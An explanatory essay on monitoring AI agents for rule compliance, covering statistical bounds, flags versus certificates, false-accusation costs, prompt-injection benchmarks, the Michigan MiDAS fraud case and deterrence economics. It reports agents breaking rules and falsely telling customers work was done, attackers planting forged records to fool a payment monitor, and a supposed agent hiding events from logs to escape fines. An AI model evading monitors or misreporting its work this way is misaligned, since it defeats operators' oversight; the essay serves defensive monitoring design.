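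When a rule never applies, n is zero, and the record will be clean whatever the violation rate, so a clean record can't rule out any rate. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, found that this is common in tests of agents. They turned the instructions in 202 skills into 4,283 conditional rules, such as "When adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas," and counted a rule as tested only if its condition arose during a run. Across five combinations of agent software and model, the average share of rules tested ranged from 39 to 46%. Successful runs tested more, 50 to 61%. A language model judged whether each rule had been tested, and it agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample.

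The test cases must also resemble those the agent will meet in use. As Kaur notes, a clean record on one mix of cases doesn't establish an upper limit on violations in another unless there is reason to think the two are similar. For example, real customers might argue harder than the simulated ones in τ²-Bench to have an expired line restored, and the agent might give in more often.

Finally, the formula assumes that the monitor would have caught every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions when a drug trial reports no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. If a monitor catches a proportion d of violations, the chance that a case passes without a correct flag is 1 − πd, and the upper bound becomes

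(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d.

With 114 cases, the bound rises from 2.6% under perfect detection to 3.7% under 70% detection. As the detection rate d approaches zero, the bound becomes uninformative. Huang's statistical monitor caught none of the forbidden restorations, so a lack of flags from it would have been no evidence that the rule was followed, however many runs it checked.

### Silence and certificates compared

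An operator looking at a single run wants to know how likely it is that the agent broke the rule in that run. Bayes' rule combines the chance of a violation before seeing the monitor's report with the chance of getting that report from violating and compliant runs:

Pr(violation | report) = Pr(report | violation) × Pr(violation) / Pr(report).

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real monitor. Suppose that the agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs. One monitor only raises flags. It catches 70% of violations and falsely accuses the agent in 10% of compliant runs. Another issues certificates to 80% of compliant runs and, by mistake, to 2% of violating ones. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

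| Report | Violating runs | Compliant runs | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| No flag | 150 | 8,550 | 1.7% |
| Certificate | 10 | 7,600 | 0.13% |
| No certificate | 490 | 1,900 | 20.5% |

The absence of a flag reduces the chance of a violation to about a third of its original value, while a certificate reduces it to less than a thirtieth. This is because a violating run has a 30% chance of passing without a flag but only a 2% chance of receiving a certificate. The absence of a certificate is also informative, since an operator who reviewed the 2,390 uncertified runs would find 490 of the 500 violations.

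A certificate remains strong evidence even if the monitor fails to certify many compliant runs. If it certified only 40% of them, the chance of a violation in a certified run would still be just 0.26%, though the operator would have many more unresolved runs to handle. False certificates weaken the evidence much more. The VFM, the learned verifier, approved about a fifth of the violations in real insurance calls. If the monitor in the example issued false certificates at that rate, a certified run would have a 1.3% chance of containing a violation, which is hardly better than a run the other monitor didn't flag.

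Huang reports results for a real monitor that, like the one in the example, only raises flags. This version of the statistical monitor, trained specifically on violations of the restoration rule, caught 22 of the 30 violations and wrongly flagged 42 of the other 426 runs. Its detection rate of 73% and false alarm rate of 10% are close to those in the example, but they may be worse in use because Huang set the alarm threshold with the same runs. Of the 392 runs it did not flag, 8 contained a violation. The chance of a violation was therefore 2.0% in an unflagged run, compared with 6.6% across all runs.

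A missing flag is reassuring across all the runs only because most calls had nothing to do with an expired contract. In the 32 runs where the rule applied, the agent complied only twice and the monitor missed eight violations, so the unflagged runs include eight violations and at most two compliant runs. If the operator knows that a line's contract had ended and the monitor raised no flag, the chance that the agent broke the rule is at least 80%.

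How much a certificate proves depends on the starting violation rate in the same way. If an agent broke the rule in 30 of 32 applicable runs, the certificate from the illustrative example would still leave a 27% chance of a violation. The calculation should therefore start from the violation rate among applicable runs, and a certificate is most useful for an agent that usually follows the rule.

The operator also has to find out how often the monitor makes each kind of mistake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. They show that if the records give only the number of wrong decisions, without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic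 estimate. Similarly, a record of four errors in a thousand runs is not enough to evaluate certificates. The errors could be false accusations, which would not weaken the certificates, or false certificates, which could if the thousand runs contained only a few violations.

The bound for clean records also applies to tests of the monitor, where each case is a violating run. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor certifies at most 2% of violating runs, the operator must test it on 149 independent violating runs and find that it certifies none of them. The 30 restoration violations in Huang's data would support a bound of only 9.5%, even if they were independent. If the monitor certified 9.5% of violating runs, a certified run in the example would have a 0.6% chance of being a violation instead of 0.13%.

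A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each missed 30% of violations independently, only 9% would get past both. If the second had learned from the first one's verdicts, its failure to flag anything might add no evidence of compliance.

Even reliable certificates leave doubt about a long period. If each certified run has a 0.13% chance of containing a violation and errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 1,000 runs contains a violation. The operator could claim a low violation rate for the month but not that the agent complied throughout. Zhao accepts the stronger claim only if evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. In Zhao's hypothetical case, three separately kept logs confirm that one email had the required approval, but the auditor must still match every other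 email before accepting the claim that the agent complied throughout March.

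## The cost of falsely accusing compliant agents

A false accusation makes a compliant agent's record look worse than it is, and the operator bears the consequences. Missed violations and false certificates instead make a record look too good. A false accusation may also take effect before anyone has investigated it, unlike an auditor's incorrect rejection.

### What a false accusation costs

Blocked work is the easiest cost to measure. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that administer computer systems, where a record can change after the agent reads it but before it acts. In one example, the agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it. Someone may then add an audit entry to the record, which is harmless, or a new validation may fail, which makes the promotion unsafe.

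The researchers tested three kinds of guard on 1,600 harmless changes. A guard that reacts to any change in the whole system blocked the agent every time, and one that reacts to any change in the record blocked it 80% of the time. A guard that checks whether the conditions for the action still hold never blocked it. All three stopped every unsafe action in the main test, so the extra blocking did not improve safety there. However, the third guard depends on its list of conditions, and it let through all five further hazards that the list did not cover.

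Blocking can also look more useful than it is. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that makes an agent withhold its answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tool results. With GPT-4o mini, the agent withheld its answer on 33.5% of tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

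If people check the flags before anyone acts on them, false accusations waste the reviewers' time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for runs in which an agent reports success at a task it has failed. When the detector flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of these failures, but half of its flags are false alarms. In 1,000 runs, a reviewer would read 100 and find 50 failures. That may still be worthwhile, since the best language-model judge found only 13% of the failures with the same number of flags.

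Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people overseeing an agent. The benchmark measures how often monitors raise false alarms, but not how reviewers respond to them. Still, if 97 of every 100 flags are wrong, a reviewer may be tempted to dismiss them all unread, since doing so would be right 97% of the time.

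Finally, if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train the agent, each false accusation penalises correct behaviour. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), which tests monitors on chains of reasoning that contain no errors. One of these monitors was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and which developers can use in training. It flagged 3.63% of the correct chains on one benchmark and 41.09% on another. These figures don't measure how much harm such errors do in training. In the telecom case, an agent penalised for half of its correct sales might learn to avoid selling data instead of learning to check usage first. The penalty would also deter violations less, since complying would no longer protect the agent from it.

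### Alarms on harmless runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows how many false alarms general rules can produce. The researchers replayed recorded runs from two collections. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, and a smaller set of runs contains no attack. STAC has 483 chains of calls that each look harmless until the last one does damage. Five rules required an earlier approval for destructive actions, for switching off protections, for payments, for sending data out, and for operating devices or changing settings. The first of them reads

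G ∀a (destructive(a) ⇒ O approved(a)),

where O again means "now or at some earlier point".

The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains. The table shows the results for AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| AgentDojo runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

There were only 123 harmless runs, so the overall rate of 29.3% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0% to 37.8%.

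The false alarms occur because an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and then leaves the agent to work, with no opportunity to approve anything later. No trace contains an approval, so the rule for payments flags every payment, including the many that banking customers request as well as the attacker's. Better software would not have helped, since four monitoring programs, one of them with a formally verified algorithm, raised exactly the same 347 flags on the STAC chains.

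The rules might do better with agents that ask before they act. In 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, the user gave explicit permission in 52.5% of cases before the agent changed anything. Those runs have no attack labels, though, so they cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch.

Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark, so each flag is less likely to be correct. Suppose the overall AgentDojo rates held over 10,000 runs, and 1% of those runs contained a violation, meaning a successful attack.

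| | Violating runs | Compliant runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 2,901 | 2,971 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 6,999 | 7,029 |
| All runs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 2,971 flags, or about 2.4%, would be correct. With the banking rates, the share would be 1.2%, so a flag would give the operator almost no information beyond the starting rate of 1%. For half of the flags to be correct at the overall detection rate, the rules could flag no more than about 0.7% of compliant runs. The study recommends using the general rules to select runs for human review, and advises against using them to block actions.

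### Why VIGIL's figures look better

*VIGIL*, the system for enforcing rules on agents' skills, caught 69 of 72 violating runs in its main test and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones, so 89.6% of its 77 flags were right. The difference between this figure and the 2.4% above does not mean that VIGIL is almost forty times as reliable.

Much of the difference comes from how common violations were among the runs. Nearly half of the runs in VIGIL's test contained a violation. If only 1% had, the same detection and false alarm rates would have produced about 96 correct flags and 990 false ones in 10,000 runs, so only 8.8% of the flags would have been right. If violations had been as common in the runs checked by the five general rules as in VIGIL's test, about 68% of those rules' flags would have been right. VIGIL also reports 89.5% precision on 629 AgentDojo cases, but about 300 of those counted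 as violations.

VIGIL also discarded sampled runs if the trace lacked the evidence to judge the rule or if the rule was ambiguous. That is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it removes the runs in which a monitor is most likely to accuse an agent wrongly. The AgentDojo replay kept such runs, and every run in it lacked evidence of approval. VIGIL took its rules from each skill's documentation, and its labels recorded whether the agent broke them. The replay applied the same five rules throughout, and its labels recorded whether an attack had succeeded.

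VIGIL's trial on published skills is closer to what an operator would see. In 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, it raised 44 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 34, or 77%. One false alarm in the main test involved a skill whose documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The language model that translated the rule left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

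### When to flag, certify or review

Since no monitor is free of errors, an operator needs a way to decide when a verdict is certain enough to act on. Let p be the probability that the agent broke the rule, given all the evidence about the run. Suppose that a false accusation costs A, a false certificate costs M, and a review costs R. Suppose also that a review always establishes the truth, and that correct flags and certificates cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

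- Flag: (1 − p)A, because the flag is wrong if the agent complied.
- Certify: pM, because the certificate is wrong if the agent broke the rule.
- Review: R, whatever the agent did.

Certifying has a lower expected loss than reviewing if pM < R, which means p < R/M. Flagging has a lower expected loss than reviewing if (1 − p)A < R, which means p > 1 − R/A. The operator should therefore certify when p is below R/M, flag when p is above 1 − R/A, and review everything in between. With A = 20, M = 200 and R = 2, the thresholds are 1% and 90%.

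The middle range disappears when the cost of a review, R, is at least AM/(A + M), about 18.2 in the example. The operator would then certify below A/(A + M), or 9.1%, and flag above it.

At the example's costs, flags from the general AgentDojo rules should be reviewed because only 2.4% are right. Treating all 2,971 as violations would cost 58,020 (2,901 false flags × 20), while reviewing them would cost 5,942. Even VIGIL's flags, 89.6% of which are right, fall just short of the upper limit and need review. The illustrative monitors compared earlier fall on different sides of the lower limit: a run without a flag had a 1.7% chance of a violation and would still need review, whereas a run with a certificate had a 0.13% chance and would not.

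The harm from a false accusation depends on the rule and on what the flag triggers. Blocking the sale of a gigabyte of data until the agent has checked usage causes a delay of a few seconds, but shutting the agent down mid-call could leave a customer without service. Zheng and colleagues compare guards using a related sum, which adds penalties for unsafe actions, tasks that do not end safely, and additional checks and referrals to a person.

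The limits also change if reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly clears 10% of violations and the operator certifies those runs. The expected cost of a review rises from R to R + 0.1pM. In the example, the upper limit, above which flagging has a lower expected cost than reviewing, falls from 90% to 45% because sending a probable violation to review now risks a costly false certificate. The lower limit rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

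A low probability of violation does not by itself justify a certificate. If customers skipped the diagnostic in only 0.5% of calls, every call would fall below the 1% limit, including those for which the operator has no phone log. Without evidence from the run, the operator can decide a review is not worth doing, but should leave the verdict unresolved.

### Evidence that clears an agent

A monitor that also looks for evidence of compliance can withdraw some of its own accusations. The AgentDojo study tried this with payments. Under the general rule, any payment without an approval raised a flag. Under a more specific rule, the monitor first looked for the payee in the account's earlier transactions and flagged the payment only if it found no match:

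G ∀p (transfer(p) ⇒ O known_payee(p)).

Suppose an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in those transactions. In an attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. Both runs have the same three types of action, so a monitor that checks only the type of action cannot tell the runs apart.

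The specific rule flagged 24.0% of harmless banking runs, down from 44.0% under the general rule, but it also caught fewer successful attacks (70.0% instead of 79.2%). These figures are for the payment rule alone, so they differ from the banking results for all five rules. The comparison includes only 25 harmless runs, but the effect also appeared in a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs by various models, where the specific rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged. It could not add any flags, because every payment that breaks the specific rule also breaks the general one.

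Attackers have a reason to forge evidence that can clear an agent. The researchers inserted a line formatted as a transaction record, naming the attacker's account, into the agent's reading material. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the 403 runs it had previously flagged. The researchers changed the rule so that the monitor accepted a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who could forge a matching lookup, or who controlled the system that answers it, would still get past the monitor.

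### When missing proof counts as a violation

Two-sided monitoring can also create false accusations, because the designer of a monitor that looks for proof of compliance may be tempted to treat missing proof as a violation. Progent, one of the systems VIGIL used for comparison, turns a policy into a list of permitted calls and blocks everything else. It blocked 47 of the 80 harmless runs, every time because its list omitted an allowed call. Despite this strictness, it also missed 32 of the 72 violations.

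A gate that relies on its own record of a task can make the same error. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents projects with up to 18 steps, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. A language model read the project plan and recorded which steps depended on which. A gate used this record to refuse any step that was cancelled, already done, or still waiting for another step.

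On ten-step projects, the gate raised the share that Qwen3-235B completed without an error from 38% to 98%. Most of the remaining errors were omissions of steps the agent should have carried out. Of the 68 omissions in ten test settings, 35 occurred because the record wrongly showed a step as waiting, so the gate blocked work that was due.

Refusals did further harm when the agent did not learn of them in time, because a wrongly refused agent may then tell the customer that everything is done. In tests with the smaller model Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply presented the work as completed in 70 of 86 refused attempts. When the gate reported the refusal in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

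The researchers also compared two gates that assigned the burden of proof differently. They used PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent has to carry out tasks when a certain event occurs or at a certain time. The first gate blocked a task unless a language model had found evidence that it was due, so it blocked tasks that the agent chose at the right time without having read the clock. The second gate blocked a task only if the record showed that it was finished or cancelled.

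| Qwen3.6-35B on PM-Bench | Refusals per run | Refused although due | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | – | 0.63 |
| Refuse unless shown to be due | 21.5 | 16.8 | 0.55 |
| Refuse only if shown to be finished or cancelled | 6.5 | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| No gate, but the agent sees the record | – | – | 0.72 |

The agent did worse with the gate that demanded evidence than with no gate. The gate's language model recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due, so when evidence was missing, the monitor had usually overlooked something. The agent could have read the clock and tried again, but the gate did not report a refusal until the next step. Simply showing the agent the record worked best.

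Gates work better when a database can show whether an action is allowed. For the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, Zhang and colleagues wrote the policy's conditions, such as which reservations a customer may cancel, into a gate. With the gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and its forbidden changes fell from 26 to none. When the researchers replayed the benchmark's own correct solutions, the gate allowed all 49 changes. The gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden change.

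Requiring an agent to prove compliance before it acts can therefore be reasonable if the proof is easy to obtain and the agent learns from the gate at once what is missing. The top-up rule meets both conditions, because the agent can look up the customer's usage and then retry the sale. Even so, the refusal should not be recorded as a violation. The diagnostic rule fails the first condition, because the agent cannot obtain the phone's log by trying harder, so a missing log should leave the verdict unresolved.

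Michigan's unemployment agency placed the burden of proof on claimants. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system MiDAS searched for claimants whose records did not match their employers' reports and decided whether they had committed fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. A claimant who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a default finding of intentional fraud. MiDAS had no way of determining intent, and some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional.

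Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could seize their tax refunds and wages to collect the money. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, which she said she never noticed. A year later it charged her $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reported reversing 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The often-quoted error rate of 93% came from an earlier review of only some cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The computer had often found a real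 overpayment and then treated an unanswered letter as proof of intent. Separate verdicts would have recorded the overpayment as established and the intent as unresolved.

Even in cases that the computer had passed to an investigator, the agency also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between their reversal rates does not measure what the investigators contributed. But the court noted that staff could decide cases using the same rules as the computer, and a reviewer who applies those rules will repeat its errors.

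The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Its notice *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (2024) describes a further $20 million settlement that a state court approved in January 2023. In a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the claimants' right to due process. Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

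## How flags and certificates change incentives

A false accusation can also change how an agent behaves. Suppose the phone company buys its support agent from a supplier and deducts money for every flag, or trains its own agent and deducts points from the agent's score instead. The deductions work only if the supplier or the agent does better by complying than by breaking the rule, and the monitor's mistakes reduce that advantage.

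### Fines and monitoring errors

Let g be the gain from breaking a rule, such as the time an agent saves by skipping a usage check, and let f be the fine for each flag. The monitor falsely accuses a compliant agent with probability e₁ and misses a violation with probability e₂. A compliant agent then expects to lose e₁f, while an agent that breaks the rule gains g and expects to lose (1 − e₂)f. The fine deters the violation if

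g − (1 − e₂)f < −e₁f, which gives f/g > 1/(1 − e₁ − e₂).

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) derive this condition in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*. It goes back to a 1986 model by the economist Ivan Png. With a perfect monitor, a fine just above the gain is enough to deter violations. If the monitor falsely accuses 10% of compliant agents and misses 40% of violations, the fine must be more than twice the gain. If either error rate then rises by ten percentage points, the fine must be more than two and a half times the gain.

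A monitor that misses almost no violations can therefore still deter them poorly if it also flags many compliant runs. In banking, the general AgentDojo rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, so a fine would have to exceed 5.5 times the gain from a violation to deter it. If the miss and false-flag rates (e₁ + e₂) add up to 1 or more, no fine works, because the monitor flags compliant agents at least as often as violating ones. In *VIGIL*'s comparison, Progent blocked 59% of harmless runs but only 56% of violating ones, so fining every blocked run would have given the agent a slight reason to break the rules, and a larger fine would have strengthened it.

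The two errors have equal weight only if the agent cares about its average result and not about risk. For a risk-averse person, losing a given sum hurts more the less money they have. Somebody who complies and pays a fine anyway has not made the gain g, and so is poorer than a violator facing the same fine. If w is their starting wealth and U(x) the value they place on having x, then

U(w) − U(w − f) > U(w + g) − U(w + g − f).

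The harm from a false accusation is greater than the benefit of escaping a deserved fine, so false accusations weaken deterrence more than missed violations do.

### A theft experiment

Rizzolli and Stanca tested this with 192 students in Milan. Each student decided whether to take €10 from an anonymous partner, knowing how likely they were to be fined €10 if they stole and if they didn't. Those who stole kept the money even if they were fined.

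In the first study, 48 students made this decision under several combinations of errors. Without errors, a thief always paid the fine and ended up where they had started, and 29.2% stole. The share rose to 81.3% when half of all thefts went unpunished, and to 86.5% when every thief and half of the honest students paid the fine. In both cases stealing brought an average gain of €5. The difference between the two shares was only marginally significant.

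In the second study, 144 other students each made a single decision. The table shows what they could end up with. Where there are two amounts, both were equally likely.

| Starting money | Error | If honest | If stealing | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thefts missed | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| €10 | Half of honest students fined | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| €0 | Half of thefts missed | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |
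| €20 | Half of honest students fined | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |

Rizzolli and Stanca found no significant difference between the effects of false accusations and missed violations once they accounted for risk aversion. The top two rows alone suggest that false accusations do more damage, but the bottom two point to a different explanation. In the rows with 91.7% and 94.4%, stealing gave a student an even chance of having €10 instead of nothing. In the rows with 75.0% and 77.8%, it gave an even chance of having €20 instead of €10, which is worth less to a risk-averse person. They found no sign that students stole more because an undeserved fine felt unfair, although nobody else saw who had paid a fine, so shame could play no part.

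The result applies to an AI agent only as far as the agent, or whoever profits from it, is averse to risk. A small supplier that one large fine could ruin resembles the students. Training that maximises an agent's average score values ten points the same whatever the total, so false accusations and missed violations would weaken deterrence equally. The operator would still have a reason to avoid false accusations, because penalties cost something to impose. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) point out that a court pays for the punishment when it convicts an innocent person but saves that expense when it wrongly acquits a guilty one.

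### Accusing the wrong agent

The formula assumes that an agent can avoid false accusations by breaking the rule, since a violator can only be accused correctly. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that this is often untrue. Someone who does not rob a bank may still go to prison for another person's robbery, but robbing the bank would not remove that risk. If e₃ is the chance of punishment for someone else's act, a violator expects to lose (1 − e₂)f + e₃f and a compliant person expects to lose e₃f. The difference is (1 − e₂)f, so e₃ has no direct effect on the decision whether to comply.

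Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that each conviction of the wrong person lets a guilty one go free. In their example, a criminal has a 50% chance of paying a $50 fine, which deters anyone who would gain less than $25. If there is a 10% chance that courts convict the wrong person, the chance of convicting the right one falls to 40%, and the fine deters only those who would gain less than $20. Lando had considered this effect and thought it small, since the police might never have caught the real offender. Even if wrongful convictions amounted to 10% of offences, and 30% of them had ended a search that would have found the real offender, eliminating them would raise the expected sanction by only about three percentage points.

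The disagreement is about what would have happened without the mistake, which is usually clear for software agents. Suppose two support agents share an account, and the log attributes one agent's unchecked sale to the other. With a correct log, the monitor would have flagged the right agent, so the mix-up weakens deterrence as Garoupa and Rizzolli describe. But it does so because the monitor missed a violation, not because it falsely accused the other agent.

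Lando accepts the original formula for mistakes about what somebody did, but only if that person has just two options. Drivers who know that a speed camera is slightly inaccurate can drive well below the limit to be safe. They might as well drive faster only if the reading hardly depends on their speed. A support agent could similarly take an extra usage reading, or it could stop selling data. If an honest sale is worth v to the agent, selling is worthwhile only when v exceeds e₁f. With a fine of 20 and a false accusation rate of 10%, the agent would turn down every sale worth less than 2. Raising the fine to make up for a poor monitor therefore discourages legitimate work.

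The rate e₁ also depends on how often anyone examines compliant behaviour. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence*, a 2015 working paper, observes that people who act lawfully are generally less likely to end up in court. Suppose the phone company reviews only calls that lead to a complaint, and 5% of compliant calls do. If the reviewer wrongly flags a fifth of those compliant calls, e₁ is 1%. A monitor that judges every call needs a much lower error rate per verdict to keep e₁ that low.

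Some penalties also shrink as false accusations become more common. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, argues that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful. A phone company that chooses suppliers by their flags faces the same problem. Suppose 5% of runs contain a violation and the monitor catches 60% of them. If it also flags 10% of clean runs, 24% of its flags are correct. If it flags 20% of clean runs, only 14% are correct, and a sensible buyer will give a supplier's flags less weight.

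### Adding a reward for certificates

A two-sided monitor gives the operator a second instrument, a reward b for each certificate. Let s and u be the chances of a certificate for a compliant and a violating agent, and let d and a be the chances of a flag for a violating and a compliant one. (In the earlier notation, d is 1 − e₂ and a is e₁.) A compliant agent expects bs − fa, and a violating agent expects g + bu − fd. Compliance pays when

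b(s − u) + f(d − a) > g.

Take a gain of 10, a fine of 10, and a monitor with these invented rates:

| | Certificate | Flag | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Agent breaks the rule | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The fine alone contributes 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5, which is less than the gain from breaking the rule. A reward of 8 adds 8 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 5.6, bringing the total to 10.6, slightly more than the gain. The agent now expects 6.2 from complying and 5.6 from breaking the rule. The operator could instead have raised the fine above 20, but a compliant agent would then lose more than 2 per run on average and might avoid the work.

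False certificates weaken the effect of the reward because the operator ends up paying some violators too. If the monitor certified 30% of violating runs instead of 20%, the total would fall to 9.8 and breaking the rule would be profitable again. The VFM's false-certificate rate on real insurance calls was already about 20%, so in this example a monitor only somewhat worse than the VFM would make violations profitable.

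A bonus for completing the task would not have the same effect. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that pay should rise with a result only where a better result is evidence of more effort. In its example, profit is the sum of effort, at most 0.9, and luck, either 0 or 1. A profit of 1.0 proves that the worker was lucky and made no effort, while a profit of 0.1 proves some effort, so the larger profit can deserve less pay. Task success can mislead in the same way, since a bonus for it would have rewarded most of the forbidden restorations in Huang's telecom runs.

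The reward also leaves a loophole. An agent that could break the rule and make every such run unresolved, for instance by keeping the relevant event out of the log, would receive no certificate but would also escape the fine. It would keep the whole gain of 10, which is more than the 6.2 from complying. The operator could close the loophole by deducting more than 3.8 for each unresolved run. In the example this costs compliant agents nothing because none of their runs are unresolved, but in practice a log can fail through no fault of the agent. (Rewards for agents that honestly report their own violations are a separate matter, because the agent then supplies the evidence.)

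### Penalties that hurt both sides

A fine moves money from one party to the other, but many penalties destroy value. If the phone company suspends its support agent, the supplier loses income and the company loses the service. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) study two partners who have only penalties of this kind. Each partner could gain g per period by cheating. Neither sees what the other does, but both see a sign that is more likely if someone cheats. When the sign appears, they can stop cooperating, which hurts both.

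Suppose the sign appears with probability p if both partners are honest and lp if one cheats, where l is the likelihood ratio. If each partner loses F when the sign appears, cheating raises a partner's expected loss by F(lp − p). To deter cheating, this must be at least g, so the smallest sufficient F is g/(p(l − 1)). Honest partners still see the sign with probability p. Their expected loss per period is therefore

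pF = g/(l − 1).

This is the loss from deterrence, and cooperation breaks down if it exceeds the value of cooperating. The loss depends on how much more likely the sign becomes when someone cheats, not on how common the sign is.

The difference between signs of bad and good conduct follows from this formula. Suppose that in a given week customers complain about 1% of compliant agents and 10% of violating ones, and praise 10% of compliant agents and 1% of violating ones. Each signal is then ten times as likely after the conduct it indicates. But partners who can only penalise would have to use praise by penalising agents who receive none, and that includes 90% of compliant agents. The table shows the cost of deterrence for a gain of 10 with complaints, with praise, and with a receipt that the system issues for 99% of compliant agents and 2% of violating ones.

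| Event that triggers the penalty | If compliant | If violating | Likelihood ratio | Cost of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1.1 |
| No praise | 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 100 |
| No receipt | 1% | 98% | 98 | 0.1 |

Praise and receipts are both evidence of good conduct, but the partners can use the receipt because compliance nearly always produces one. A missing receipt is therefore strong evidence of a violation, and stronger here than a complaint. The likelihood ratio of a missing certificate is (1 − u)/(1 − s), which grows quickly as s approaches 1. A certificate meant to deter violations should therefore go to almost every compliant agent, although one used only as evidence need not.

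Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce show that timing also matters by letting signs arrive at random moments and shortening the period between the partners' decisions. Suppose complaints arrive on average once a day for a compliant agent and twice a day for a violating one, while praise arrives twice a day for a compliant agent and once a day for a violating one. If the partners decide every hour, the loss from deterrence is about 1.04g with complaints but 23.5g with praise, because both kinds of agent usually go an hour without praise. As the period shrinks, the loss approaches g with complaints but grows without limit with praise. If an agent instead behaves the same way all day and the partners judge the day as a whole, a day without praise is 2.7 times as likely for a violating agent, and the loss with praise falls to 0.58g. The paper also shows that reporting accumulated information more quickly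 can reduce cooperation when the partners are patient.

These results hold only if the partners cannot pay each other. If the phone company can pay its supplier, it can offer a bonus for praise. With a bonus of 111, complying rather than cheating raises the supplier's expected income by 111 × (0.10 − 0.01) ≈ 10, which matches the gain from cheating. A compliant supplier would receive an average of 11.1 a week in bonuses, and the company could reduce the fixed fee by the same amount. A fine of 111 for each complaint deters cheating equally well, and the company could raise the fee by 1.1 to cover the average cost of undeserved complaints. Neither scheme destroys any value, so complaints lose the advantage they had under joint punishment.

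Complaints still have an advantage, though a smaller one, if the supplier dislikes risk. A compliant supplier's weekly income would have a standard deviation of about 33 under the bonus and 11 under the fine, because it would receive praise by chance more often than a complaint. But a small supplier may be unable to pay a fine of 111, whereas a large phone company can easily pay a bonus of that size. In training, deducting points wastes nothing directly, so the joint cost does not arise. It does arise when the operator responds to a flag by taking a working agent out of service.

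### Interpreting a missing certificate

A certificate may also be missing because whoever holds the evidence chose to withhold it. In Milgrom's game, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot falsify any. The buyer decides how much to buy. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in 1980.

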